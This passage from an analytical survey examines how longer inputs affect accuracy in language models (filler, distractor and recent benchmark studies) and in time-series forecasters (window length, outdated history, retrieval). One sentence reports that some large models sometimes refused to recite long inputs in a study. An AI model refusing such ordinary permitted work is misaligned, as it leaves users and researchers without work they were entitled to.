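| Llama, sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, word problems | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, coding | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
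| Mistral, sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, word problems | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, coding | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |
| Average | 66.5 | −40.6 | −23.7 | −26.2 | −13.7 |

(The accuracy without filler varied slightly between experiments, and each change is relative to its own starting level.)

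On average, replacing the essays with spaces removed about 17 points of the loss, and moving the evidence next to the question removed another 10, leaving about 14. Du and colleagues conclude that input length by itself harms performance, even with perfect retrieval and no distraction.

### What could still explain the drop

The experiments do not fully support that conclusion, because each control leaves a different cause in place. Hiding the filler leaves an empty gap of 30,000 positions, which would rarely occur in training, and in the earlier test on Qwen2.5-1.5B such a gap alone made performance worse. Du and colleagues also suspect that training gave the models a positional bias.

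Putting spaces before the evidence leaves no gap between the evidence and the question, but the model can still attend to the spaces. They carry almost no content, yet under the dilution formula 30,000 of them can receive a lot of attention weight. A long run of spaces is also unusual input, and may cause the model to process the document as if it were damaged.

Hiding the filler and placing it before the evidence would remove both causes. For these two models, the result is predictable without an experiment because both use RoPE. If all the visible tokens keep their distances from one another and the model cannot attend to anything else, its output is the same as for the short prompt, apart from rounding. A longer prompt must therefore reduce accuracy through distance, competition for attention or the content of the filler.

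It is also unclear how well the recital test measures retrieval, because the model did not recite anything in the runs that measured accuracy. Copying a passage is fairly easy once it has begun, since each copied word helps the model locate the next. On the exam questions, by contrast, the model was instructed to give only the number of the option. A model that can copy every word may still fail to bring the right facts together in a single step.

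One of the paper's examples does show a failure of reasoning. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, the model's answer correctly gave x2 as 100, but a few lines later stated that the value of x2 was unavailable and that x3 could not be found.

Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and some of the tests are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell 70 points from its starting level with 26,250 hidden tokens, but only 50 points with 30,000. The general decline is clear, but small differences between the columns of the table are not reliable.

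The larger models in the study were much less affected. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 by putting spaces between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini got every sum right at every length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on word problems, 1.0 on exam questions and 3.1 on coding. Gemini gained 6.2 points on word problems but lost 3.9 on exam questions and 1.8 on coding.

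Claude's accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a valid option. The paper's figures for Claude on sums and coding are identical at all four lengths, so one of the two rows is presumably a mistake.

Du and colleagues did not report recital results for these three models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The evidence that accuracy falls despite near-perfect retrieval therefore comes from two small open models. It is strong for those models, and it is a reason not to treat a good retrieval score as proof that a model can use what it retrieves.

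### Distractors and indirect clues

Real prompts contain text that resembles the evidence much more closely than essays or spaces do. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, mostly by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it. Chroma sells software that selects passages for a model's prompt, so it benefits commercially if long prompts work badly. It has published its code, but its findings are better treated as a lead to check than as settled results.

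In one test, Chroma asked models what writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. A sentence hidden in the text gave the answer, which was to write every week. Chroma then added distractors, which were sentences that almost answered the question. One gave advice from a college professor, and another from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors did more harm in longer texts, and some caused more errors than others.

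When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could not find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A score that counts only correct answers would not show this difference, which could matter a great deal to users.

Another experiment varied how closely the question matched the hidden sentence, measured as the average similarity across five embedding models (programs that turn text into vectors). With short inputs, the better models could answer even when the match was poor. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the poor matches. These models had connected the same questions and answers in short inputs, so an inability to make the connection cannot explain the decline. When the match is less obvious, the attention score of the evidence is probably closer to the scores of the surrounding text, so dilution reduces accuracy at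 a shorter input length.

Some tests also require outside knowledge. Chroma gives an example from the NoLiMa benchmark, in which the model must identify the character who has been to Helsinki. The only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so a correct answer depends on knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. Almost three-quarters of NoLiMa's questions depend on knowledge of this kind. A fall in accuracy on NoLiMa could therefore come from failing to find the clue, failing to make the inference, or both.

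Filler can also give the model more work to do. In Latent List, another test that Chroma discusses, a model must follow a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the program with operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than padding it with print commands. Neither kind of padding affects the final list, but a model has to work through the cancelling operations, or recognise that they cancel, before it can ignore them.

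Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 positions and found no notable effect of position. This conflicts with the older U-shaped pattern, but the tasks differ. Nelson Liu and colleagues used whole documents found by a search engine, most of which were related to the question. A unique sentence in unrelated text is easier to find, perhaps easy enough that position no longer matters.

### How recent models score

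The clearest improvement is in telling similar passages apart. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the user makes the same request several times in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce a particular reply, such as the third. The other replies are strong distractors, and only the order of the replies identifies the right one. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives results for the version with eight such requests. The table also includes GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over a network. Its results come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as quoted by the website Agentpedia.

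| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests (256K–512K and 512K–1M tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| MRCR, eight requests (256K–512K and 512K–1M tokens) | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GraphWalks, search (256K and 1M tokens) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, search (256K and 1M tokens) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

At the longest inputs, GPT-6 Astra scores 3.7 points short of perfect, while its predecessor falls 26.2 points short. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. The scores support this for the task of finding an exact passage among near-copies. Each score is the model's best at any level of reasoning effort, so a quick reply may be less accurate.

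GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between nodes with random names. In the search task, the model starts at one node and follows the links outwards step by step, while in an easier task it only has to list the nodes that link directly to a given one. With a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier task and 79.4 on the search. Since the length was the same, most of the difference must come from what the model had to do with the links. The length alone did not stop the model from finding them.

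The decline in search scores between 256,000 and a million tokens is harder to interpret because, as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input is also a larger network, which makes the task harder. Without a version that adds unrelated links to the same search, nobody can tell how much of Mythos 5's 11.7-point decline comes from length alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score of 87.6% on ProgramBench, where the model must write code that behaves the same way as an existing program, given the program and its documentation but not its source code. Some runs filled the whole million-token window. The result shows that the model can do useful work over very long inputs, but the score is an average over tasks of different sizes, so it does not show how accuracy changes with input length.

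A large context window lets a model accept more text but does not guarantee that it will use that text accurately. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and its companion page *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* list windows of a million tokens for both models. How accurately a model uses its input depends on the task, as Mythos 5's two GraphWalks scores show.

These results suggest that the failures of 2023 are partly out of date. Strong models no longer miss a passage just because it is one of several similar ones in half a million tokens. In 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 could already add three numbers across 30,000 spaces without error. Tasks that combine many parts of a long input are still harder, and so are the long conversations described in the previous section, in which the model's own earlier guesses reduce its accuracy.

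### When a longer prompt keeps helping

Most of the tests above put one relevant passage into a growing mass of irrelevant text, which is the case in which length should do the most harm. In many real tasks, the relevant material grows with the prompt. The dilution formula then gives a different result. If a share r of the items is relevant, and each of them scores Δ above the rest, the relevant items together receive a weight of

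r·e^Δ / (r·e^Δ + 1 − r)

If Δ and the fraction of relevant items stay fixed, the window length does not affect the relevant items' share of the weight. For example, with Δ = 5 and one item in ten relevant, the relevant items get 94% of the weight whether the prompt has a thousand items or a million.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind put hundreds or thousands of solved examples into prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On many tasks, including translation into languages with little training text, the model did much better than with a handful of examples. On some tasks, performance peaked and then declined as the number of examples grew.

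The examples help partly through process identification, since each one is further evidence about the rule that connects questions to answers. For example, suppose the prompt labels favourable film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive". An ideal predictor might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against this reversed rule. If 90% of the labels follow the rule in force, each reversed label multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed rule by 9, so three bring the odds close to even and five make them about 59 to 1 in favour. Gemini also followed the usual meaning when it had few reversed examples and switched when it had many, though it needed far more than five.

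Long prompts also help when nobody knows in advance which part will matter. Suppose a search tool picks out a few pages of a manual and includes the right one 80% of the time. If the model answers correctly 95% of the time with that page and never without it, its accuracy is 76%. The whole manual always includes the right page, so the long prompt is better even if the extra text lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 85%. In that case, the short prompt is more accurate only if the search tool finds the right page more than about 89% of the time.

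Shortening the input can also remove necessary information when the input is a whole code base, because a function may depend on definitions in dozens of files. A ProgramBench task requires the model to reproduce a complete program, so a short extract of the documentation would usually leave out behavior that the tests check.

Lufkin and colleagues found that loss on ordinary documents fell as the history doubled twelve times. This is compatible with the drops in question-answering accuracy. Their measure averages over every token of a continuing text, and many parts of the earlier text can help predict names, style and subject. The other pages do not help answer a question about one paragraph once that paragraph is in the prompt. For the same reason, the best length of about 6,000 tokens that Shi and colleagues found for one model does not carry over to other tasks.

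### Prompting and training remedies

The simplest remedy is to put the evidence close to the question. In Du and colleagues' experiments with spaces, this reduced the average drop in accuracy from 24 points to 14. It works only if the user knows where the evidence is or a program can find it.

Du and colleagues also tested a method in which the model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers the question from a fresh prompt containing only those passages and the question. On word problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the gain was unrelated to length, since the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler. With the method, filler lowered accuracy by about 10 points instead of 35.

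The method did less for GPT-4o on RULER, where the model has to find the documents that answer a question among many that do not. On the harder of two question sets, accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 68.4% to 72.4%, the largest gain at any length. But accuracy still fell by 7.8 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, compared with 8.0 points without the method. A shorter second prompt helps the model reason, but it can't restore a document that the model failed to copy in the first step. Du and colleagues note that for the small open models, such failures made the method less accurate on RULER than answering directly.

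Models that write out their reasoning may already get part of this benefit, because they can copy the relevant facts into their own text before answering. That would fit the high scores of recent reasoning models, although the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra does not test this explanation. A model must also find the right passage before it can copy from it.

Training can improve the search itself. *FocuSFT* (May 2026) starts from the observation that in ordinary fine-tuning, five tokens at the start of the input absorbed 30.1% of the attention, more than twice as much as the whole content of the input. The model therefore learns from predictions that make little use of that content. To counter this, the method does two things for each training example:

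1. It adds a small set of temporary weights and trains them for two steps on that example, which shifts attention towards the useful parts of the input.
2. It then trains the model's permanent weights with the temporary ones in place, and discards the temporary ones afterwards.

During training, input tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which removes one reason for an attention sink to form at the first token. After training, the model runs normally.

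The experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 conversations of at most 4,096 tokens and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On the BABILong reasoning questions, the method scored 14.2 points higher at 4,000 tokens, 10.2 higher at both 8,000 and 16,000, and 9.6 higher at 32,000. The gain was largest at the shortest length, so the method improved accuracy on these questions overall but did not slow its decline as length increased.

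The new method's benefit did grow with length on a task that requires finding the most common words in a text. As the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 72.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 97.8% to 81.1% with the new method. The answer depends on words throughout the text, so a model that places less attention on the opening tokens should have more of an advantage. On a search for several hidden values, where ordinary fine-tuning already scored 94.6% at 8,000 tokens, the new method added less than one percentage point.

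Summarising shortens the prompt but loses information. In long programming sessions, many systems replace a full context window with a summary and continue from there. According to OpenAI, each summary can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed, and repeated summaries compress the same material further. In OpenAI's Codex programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows. The model can then recover a missing detail if the notes contain enough to prompt a search for it.

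## Forecasting numerical series: seasonal gains and outdated history

Old values in a numerical series can remain useful for a long time, as when last winter's electricity demand helps predict this winter's, or they can reflect conditions that no longer hold. For several years, it was also unclear whether transformers could use old values at all.

### Why early transformers gained little from longer windows

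In 2022, Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared several transformers designed for long-range forecasting with a single linear layer, which forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the look-back window. The linear model improved as the window grew, but the transformers mostly did not, and some got worse. The linear model's improvement shows that the older values contained usable information, so the transformers' failure to gain from them was learning error.

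PatchTST, a transformer that Yuqi Nie and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, did improve with longer windows, as did many later designs. Earlier transformers typically treated every time step as a token. PatchTST groups the steps into overlapping patches of 16, each starting 8 steps after the previous one, so a window of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens. A patch can show a pattern that a single hourly reading can't, such as a morning rise, and the model's attention is spread over fewer tokens.

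PatchTST also treats each channel (one sensor or one customer, for example) as a separate series and uses the same weights for all of them, so every channel acts as extra training data (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026, *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*). The model rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before forecasting and reverses the rescaling afterwards, which helps when the level of a series drifts. The benefit depends on the data. For SparseTSF, a very small linear model, rescaling mattered on the ETTh1 and ETTh2 electrical transformer datasets but had little effect on electricity use and road traffic.

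### The best window depends on the data, the model and the horizon

Ait Yahia and colleagues collected the errors of two small models at several window lengths. CycleNet-Linear learns a repeating cycle for each channel during training, subtracts it and forecasts the remainder with a linear layer. SparseTSF groups the values by their position in the cycle (all the 9 a.m. values, for example) and applies the same small linear map to each group. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, on series scaled to have a variance of 1 in the training data.

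| Model and dataset | L = 96 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleNet-Linear, ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| SparseTSF, ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.428 | 0.404 | 0.394 |
| CycleNet-Linear, Weather (every 10 minutes) | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| CycleNet-Linear, Electricity (hourly) | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| CycleNet-Linear, Traffic (hourly) | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| SparseTSF, Traffic (hourly) | 0.635 | 0.429 | 0.405 |

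(The two models' scores come from slightly different test procedures, so only comparisons within a row are safe.)

The largest gains are on Traffic, where a week lasts 168 steps and a 96-step window cannot cover it. SparseTSF achieved nearly three-quarters of its total improvement by 192 steps, where its error was 0.467. CycleNet improved by 16% with the longer window, compared with 36% for SparseTSF, probably because CycleNet already stores the cycle in its parameters.

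On ETTh1, CycleNet did best with 336 input steps, while SparseTSF was still improving at 720. With 720 input steps and 720 output steps, CycleNet has 519,288 parameters and SparseTSF has 925, so SparseTSF can probably use a longer window on the same data without losing accuracy.

The choice of input window can affect error more than the choice of model. A longer window lowered CycleNet's error on Traffic by 0.080. PhaseFormer's developers compared six models, including PatchTST, at a common window of 720 steps, and the models' errors differed by only 0.032. A benchmark that gives every model the same short window can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

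The best window length also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the model forecasts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the model from *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* on ETTh1 with windows from 96 to 720 hours. Forecasts 720 hours ahead kept improving as the window grew, while shorter forecasts usually did best with an intermediate window. This fits the earlier results, in which eight-day forecasts on ETTh1 needed a much longer window than one-hour forecasts on ETTh2.

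Exchange rates have no stable cycle, and forecasting them from a long window can be less accurate than repeating the latest value. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted linear maps to the past 720 days of eight exchange rates. For forecasts up to 96 days ahead, the best map had an error of 0.084, compared with 0.081 for repeating the latest value. For forecasts up to 720 days ahead, the errors were 0.916 and 0.810, respectively. A linear map can repeat the latest value by giving it all the weight, so the extra error comes from estimating the weights or from a change in the series.

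There is some evidence that the series changed between the validation and test periods. When Ait Yahia and colleagues allowed stronger regularisation, it performed better on the validation data, but the error on the 720-day test forecasts rose to 1.10. Their method first subtracts the window's mean, so shrinking the weights pulls the forecast towards the average of the past 720 days. That evidently suited the validation period better than the test period.

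### A window that reaches the previous winter

Yearly cycles are the hardest for an input window to cover. In *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forecast a winter peak in electricity demand with Chronos, a model pretrained on many kinds of series. They varied only the input length, without retraining the model. The error stayed flat with less than about 90 days of history. It dropped sharply once the window reached the previous winter's peak, roughly 275 to 300 days back, and levelled off beyond 450 days.

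The curve has the same shape as the ideal error for the weekly series described earlier, where the error did not fall until the window covered a full cycle. But the test covers only two forecast periods, and it had no control in which other data replaced the earlier winter. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that a fixed window cannot fully exploit the history. It could equally mean that one previous winter supplied most of the useful information.

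Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, ran a broader test with another pretrained forecasting model. They used 12 forecasting tasks, with data recorded at intervals from 15 minutes to a month, and limited the input to the most recent points, with caps from 64 to 8,192. They scored the whole predicted distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. With a cap of 1,024 points, the error was within 5% of its value at the 8,192-point cap, and with 4,096 it was within 1%.

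Input length is better measured in seasonal cycles than in points. Limiting the input to 64 points raised the error by 42% on hourly series but by only 3.7% on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four hours is less than three days, so it doesn't cover a full week, while 64 days covers nine.

Truncating the input is a reasonably fair test of this model because its forecasts are scored at the end of every 32-step patch during training, so it learns to forecast from both short and long histories. The flat end of the curve is weaker evidence because many of the series were short, and even at the highest cap, the typical window held only about 1,000 points.

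The 3.7% figure is an average over many dates, so it gives little weight to the few on which last year's data matters. It is therefore consistent with the winter peak, for which 64 or even 90 days of daily data were far too few. Similarly, in text, a short history was enough for most tokens even though the average loss kept falling as the history grew.

Meyer and colleagues also compared windows of 512 and 8,192 hours on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. The models forecast the next 24 hours on each of 62 days at the end of 2024. The longer window covers about 341 days, slightly too short to include the same date a year earlier.

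| Model | Error with 512 hours (megawatts) | Error with 8,192 hours (megawatts) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 348.9 | 324.2 | −7.1% |
| t0-beta | 368.9 | 334.9 | −9.2% |
| Chronos-2 (small) | 369.4 | 342.6 | −7.2% |
| TS-ICL | 358.2 | 365.4 | +2.0% |
| t0-alpha | 379.6 | 372.5 | −1.9% |
| TabICL | 463.1 | 394.2 | −14.9% |
| Moirai 2 | 456.9 | 433.5 | −5.1% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 476.6 | 453.7 | −4.8% |

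Seven of the eight models improved with the longer history, even though the shorter one already covered the daily and weekly cycles. The extra data may have helped them learn how demand responds to hot weather and holidays, which most of the models also received as inputs, or identify the process behind demand in other ways. The two t0 models gained very different amounts from the same data. TS-ICL got slightly worse, so its learning error must have grown, unless the difference over 62 days is due to chance.

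### How much outdated history is too much

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an exchange rate that is allowed to float after a long peg. Values from the peg years are then a poor guide to how the rate will move. Most changes are less drastic, and moderately outdated values can still improve a forecast.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the current mean of a series from 20 recent points with a noise variance of 1. There are also k older points, from a time when the mean differed by 0.3. If the forecaster simply averages all the points, the expected squared error of the estimate is

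1/(20 + k) + (0.3k/(20 + k))²

The first term is the error from noise, which shrinks as the number of points grows. The second is the squared bias, which arises because the older points pull the average towards the old mean.

| Older points (k) | Error from noise | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| 80 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
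| Unlimited | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The estimate is most accurate with about 8 older points. Using up to 25 is still better than using none, but using more than that is worse. If the change in the mean were only 0.15, adding more old points would always help, but if it were 1, even two old points would make the estimate worse.

The harm occurs because the simple average weights every point equally. Suppose the forecaster knows the typical size of such changes but not their direction. With 80 older points, the best weight on their average is then 0.33, rather than the simple average's 0.80, and the error falls to 0.034. For this forecaster, more old points always help, if only slightly. A trained model can weight old points this well only if it has learned how often such changes occur and how large they are.

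The harm can also be hard to detect because the total squared error in forecasting the next value includes that value's own noise variance of 1. Adding 80 old points raises the total from 1.050 to 1.068, an increase of less than 2%.

### COVID deaths and asset returns

Two tests with real data gave opposite results. In one, Meyer and colleagues found that forecasts of COVID deaths were 22% better when based on the last 64 days than on the full 182-day history. They say the early pandemic data hurt the forecasts more than it helped. This is plausible because deaths grew almost unchecked at first, while lockdowns and immunity later affected their growth.

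The model's scaling may also have contributed. It standardises each series with the mean and standard deviation of all values in the window, so months of near-zero deaths would distort the scale for the latest wave. Truncating the history removes both this distortion and the outdated dynamics, so the test does not separate their effects.

The 64-day window worked because it kept an unbroken record of the recent past, not simply because it contained less data. In another test, Meyer and colleagues hid a random 75% of the input points, which left about 45 of the 182 days scattered across the history. The error on COVID deaths was then 6.5 times as high.

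*Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts* (Bulut, 2026) found the reverse for financial returns. Five pretrained models forecast the next day's return for 56 assets on 434 dates from January 2025 to September 2026, using either the latest 64 or 256 daily returns. The table gives the mean absolute error in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Model | 256 returns | 64 returns | Increase |
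|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v3 | 155.1 | 158.2 | 3.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 155.3 | 159.8 | 4.6 |
| Moirai 2 | 156.1 | 159.7 | 3.6 |
| TimesFM 3 | 156.9 | 160.6 | 3.7 |
| Toto 2 | 156.2 | 158.0 | 1.8 |
| Always forecasting zero | 154.8 | 154.8 | 0 |

All five models did worse with the shorter window, and the differences were too consistent to put down to chance. But none of them beat a forecast of zero at either length. The longer window probably helped by keeping the models from fitting recent noise, rather than by revealing a profitable pattern in the older returns.

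A simple calculation supports this explanation. If returns are unpredictable, an estimate of the correlation between one day's return and the next has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.125 for 64 returns and 0.063 for 256. The false patterns are therefore twice as strong in the shorter window. Bulut's one-lag regressions were consistent with this, with an error of 156.8 basis points when fitted to the recent returns and 155.3 when fitted to all 256. Shortening the pretrained models' input also did more harm after large price moves, raising the error by 4.1 to 13.6 basis points. Bulut mentions sensitivity to recent shocks as one possible cause but notes that truncation also changes the input's scaling and the number of examples in it.

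The comparison is limited because Bulut chose the assets in retrospect and planned the test with 64 returns after seeing the results for 256. The models' pretraining data may also have included some of the prices.

The two results are compatible. COVID deaths followed a strong pattern that changed quickly, so 64 days were enough to identify the current pattern, and older data followed a different one. Daily returns have almost no pattern, so the main risk is fitting one that isn't there, and even outdated returns can help a model avoid that.

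### Why sensitivity to old data is not proof of harm

Bulut also tested the effect of conflicting history in a simulation, where the true probabilities are known. The simulation uses pairs of return histories, each 256 returns long. In one history of each pair, the same rule holds throughout, for example that a positive return tends to follow a positive one. In the other, the older returns follow the opposite rule, and the recent ones follow the same rule as the first history. Both histories end with the same recent returns and have the same probabilities for the next one, so any difference in expected error must come from the older returns.

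Bulut builds such pairs by simulating one series and multiplying its values by +1 or −1. Returns still tend to continue in the same direction if the sign is constant, but tend to reverse if it alternates, and the size of each return stays the same. With the stronger of two signals, the expected next return is 0.4 times the latest one, or −0.4 times after the rule reverses.

The simulation covered three kinds of process, five models and both directions of change, which makes 30 comparisons, each on 1,024 paths. With the stronger signal and a stable history, every model beat a forecast of zero on most paths. Conflicting older returns lowered that share in all 30 comparisons. In the process with realistic financial noise, the models' average gain over zero was 2.1 to 4.9 basis points with a stable history, but after a change the average ranged from a loss of 5.0 basis points to a gain of 0.3.

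Suppose a forecaster fits a regression to the whole window, but the coefficient linking each return to the next changed from −0.4 to 0.4 64 returns ago. The window holds 64 pairs of neighbouring returns that follow the new rule and 191 that follow the old one. The estimate is roughly their weighted average, (64 × 0.4 − 191 × 0.4)/255, or about −0.2. The forecaster would predict a reversal when continuation is more likely, and would do worse than someone who forecast zero. The estimate would not reach zero until about 128 returns after the change.

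The change usually affected the pretrained models' forecasts less than this regression's, but some models adjusted slowly. By 128 returns after a switch from reversal to continuation, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 beat a forecast of zero on about 65% of paths, compared with only 42% to 44% after the opposite switch. The two problems are equally hard by construction, so the models' bias towards continuation must have another cause, perhaps the series in their pretraining data.

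The test on real assets contradicts the idea that forecasters should discard old returns. A model that always forecasts zero is insensitive to old data, but it is also useless. A model that can learn a stable rule from its window has to respond to the older values there, and this makes its forecasts worse if the rule has changed. Showing that old values affect a forecast therefore shows only that the model uses them. Whether they help depends on how often the rule changes, which is fixed in the simulation but which forecasters cannot know in advance for real data. The only reliable test is to compare errors on the same real targets with and without the old values.

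### Does retrieval work better than a long window?

A model can search the history for episodes that resemble the present instead of reading all of it. *LETS Forecast* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from 1990 that finds the past stretches most similar to the latest few values and averages what followed them, giving closer matches more weight. The method is based on Takens' theorem. For a noise-free system whose state has d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive values of a single measurement (seven when d is three) are typically enough to reconstruct the state. The window being matched can therefore be short, but the history must be long enough to contain close matches.

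*Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues, May 2026) argues that retrieval is better than a long window because distant values are mostly noise. On ETTh1, lengthening PatchTST's window from 720 to 3,000 hours raised its squared error by 68%, from 0.385 to 0.647. The error rose by 73% on ETTh2 and 277% on exchange rates. RAFT, which adds the five most similar past segments to a 720-hour window, had an error of 0.379 on ETTh1.

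They attribute the rise to attention dilution. As evidence, they report the normalised entropy of PatchTST's attention, which is 1 when every patch gets the same weight. It rose from 0.952 with a window of 336 hours to 0.971 with 720 and 0.989 with 3,000.

These figures show that attention was nearly uniform, but it already was at 336 hours. The exponential of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted patches that would be just as spread out. By that measure, attention covered about 35 of 42 patches in the shortest window, 79 of 90 in the middle one and 351 of 375 in the longest. The model forecast well at 720 hours with almost uniform attention, so uniform attention alone cannot be what ruined the forecasts at 3,000. (The paper reports that this same measure fell to 0.1, which is impossible, since it cannot be less than 1.)

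The strongest evidence against dilution as the main cause is in the paper's appendix. The main experiments trained each model for at most 10 epochs. When Ahuja and colleagues trained PatchTST for up to 100 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule, its error at 3,000 hours fell to 0.426, only 8% above the 0.395 it reached at 720. Most of the 68% increase therefore came from the training recipe. They reasonably regard the need for such tuning as a practical drawback of long windows, but it does not support their dilution explanation.

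Limited training data may explain part of the remaining loss of accuracy. The exchange-rate training set covers about 4,550 days, which yields some 3,700 training examples with a 720-day window but fewer than 1,500 with a 3,000-day window, and those overlap heavily. Accuracy also fell most on this dataset. PatchTST's output layer has a separate weight for every combination of patch, internal dimension and forecast step, so it grows with both the window and the horizon. With 375 patches and a horizon of 720 hours, it has about 35 million weights. At that horizon, the longer window nearly tripled the error on ETTh1.

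Ahuja and colleagues also tested an ordinary transformer that reads every hour as a separate token, which should make dilution worse. The 3,000-hour window raised its error by 200% for forecasts 96 hours ahead but by only 17% for forecasts 720 hours ahead. Dilution depends on the number of tokens in the window, which was the same in both cases, so it probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. With only one training run per setting, some of these differences may also be due to chance. To test dilution directly, one could sharpen the trained model's attention or hide its oldest patches and see whether the forecasts recover.

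RAFT's success is also evidence against the claim that distant values are noise, because RAFT takes its extra segments from the distant past. But its lead over PatchTST with the same 720-hour window is only 1.6%. Most of the large gap in the headline result disappears when RAFT is compared with the better-trained of two PatchTST versions.

In *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (September 2026), Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues varied the input window relative to the length of the main cycle. On a dataset with readings every 15 minutes, they cut the window of six trained models from 96 steps (a full day) to 12 steps (three hours). The average error for the next day rose from 0.332 to 0.834 because the models were missing information about the daily cycle. Repeating the last complete day, the simplest possible lookup, gave an error of 0.427, which removed about 80% of the increase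 in error.

With 12-step windows, repeating the last cycle beat the trained models by 8% to 44% on four of seven datasets, but did worse on the other three, where the cycle was weak or differed between channels. Retrieval also helped less as the window grew. Cakiroglu and colleagues' lookup method had stopped helping by 96 steps on every real dataset where it helped at 12.

They explain this with a lower bound. Suppose a cycle has L positions and the window covers S of them. If the values at the other positions are uncertain, with a variance of at least v, then a predictor with nothing but the window has an average squared error of at least

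v × (1 − S/L)

over any whole number of cycles. With 12 of 96 positions covered, that is 0.875v, and it falls to zero once the window covers the cycle. The bound does not strictly apply to trained models, which can store a typical cycle in their weights, but the experiments follow the same pattern.

In 1,656 runs on artificial series, the window length at which retrieval stopped helping rose with cycle length (correlation 0.71) and was only weakly related to the forecast horizon (−0.23). When patterns recurred at random times instead of regularly, the largest gains from retrieval shrank from 7–19% to 1–3%.

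On this account, retrieval should add little to a 720-hour window, which already covers 30 days, including four full weeks. RAFT's lead of 1.6% is consistent with that. Cakiroglu and colleagues accept the May study as a case of noise in very long windows, but their own tests on real data stop at 96 steps, so those tests add no evidence about such windows. Retrieval looks most promising when the relevant cycle is too long for any practical window, as with a yearly peak in hourly data.

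Retrieval can still select outdated history, because it chooses episodes by resemblance. Nguyen and colleagues warn that after a change of regime, a close match from the old regime can produce a confident but wrong forecast. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested retrieval on exchange-rate data they had kept out of all earlier development, and it raised the error by 18.8%.

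## Purchases, student answers and health records: longer histories of people

Records of what people do vary far more in length than the series in the previous section. On a shopping site, most customers have a handful of purchases and a few have thousands. Raising the maximum sequence length therefore affects only a few customers, but it affects them a great deal, and they may be unlike the rest. This makes experiments on the best length easy to misread.

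### The best maximum length for BERT4Rec

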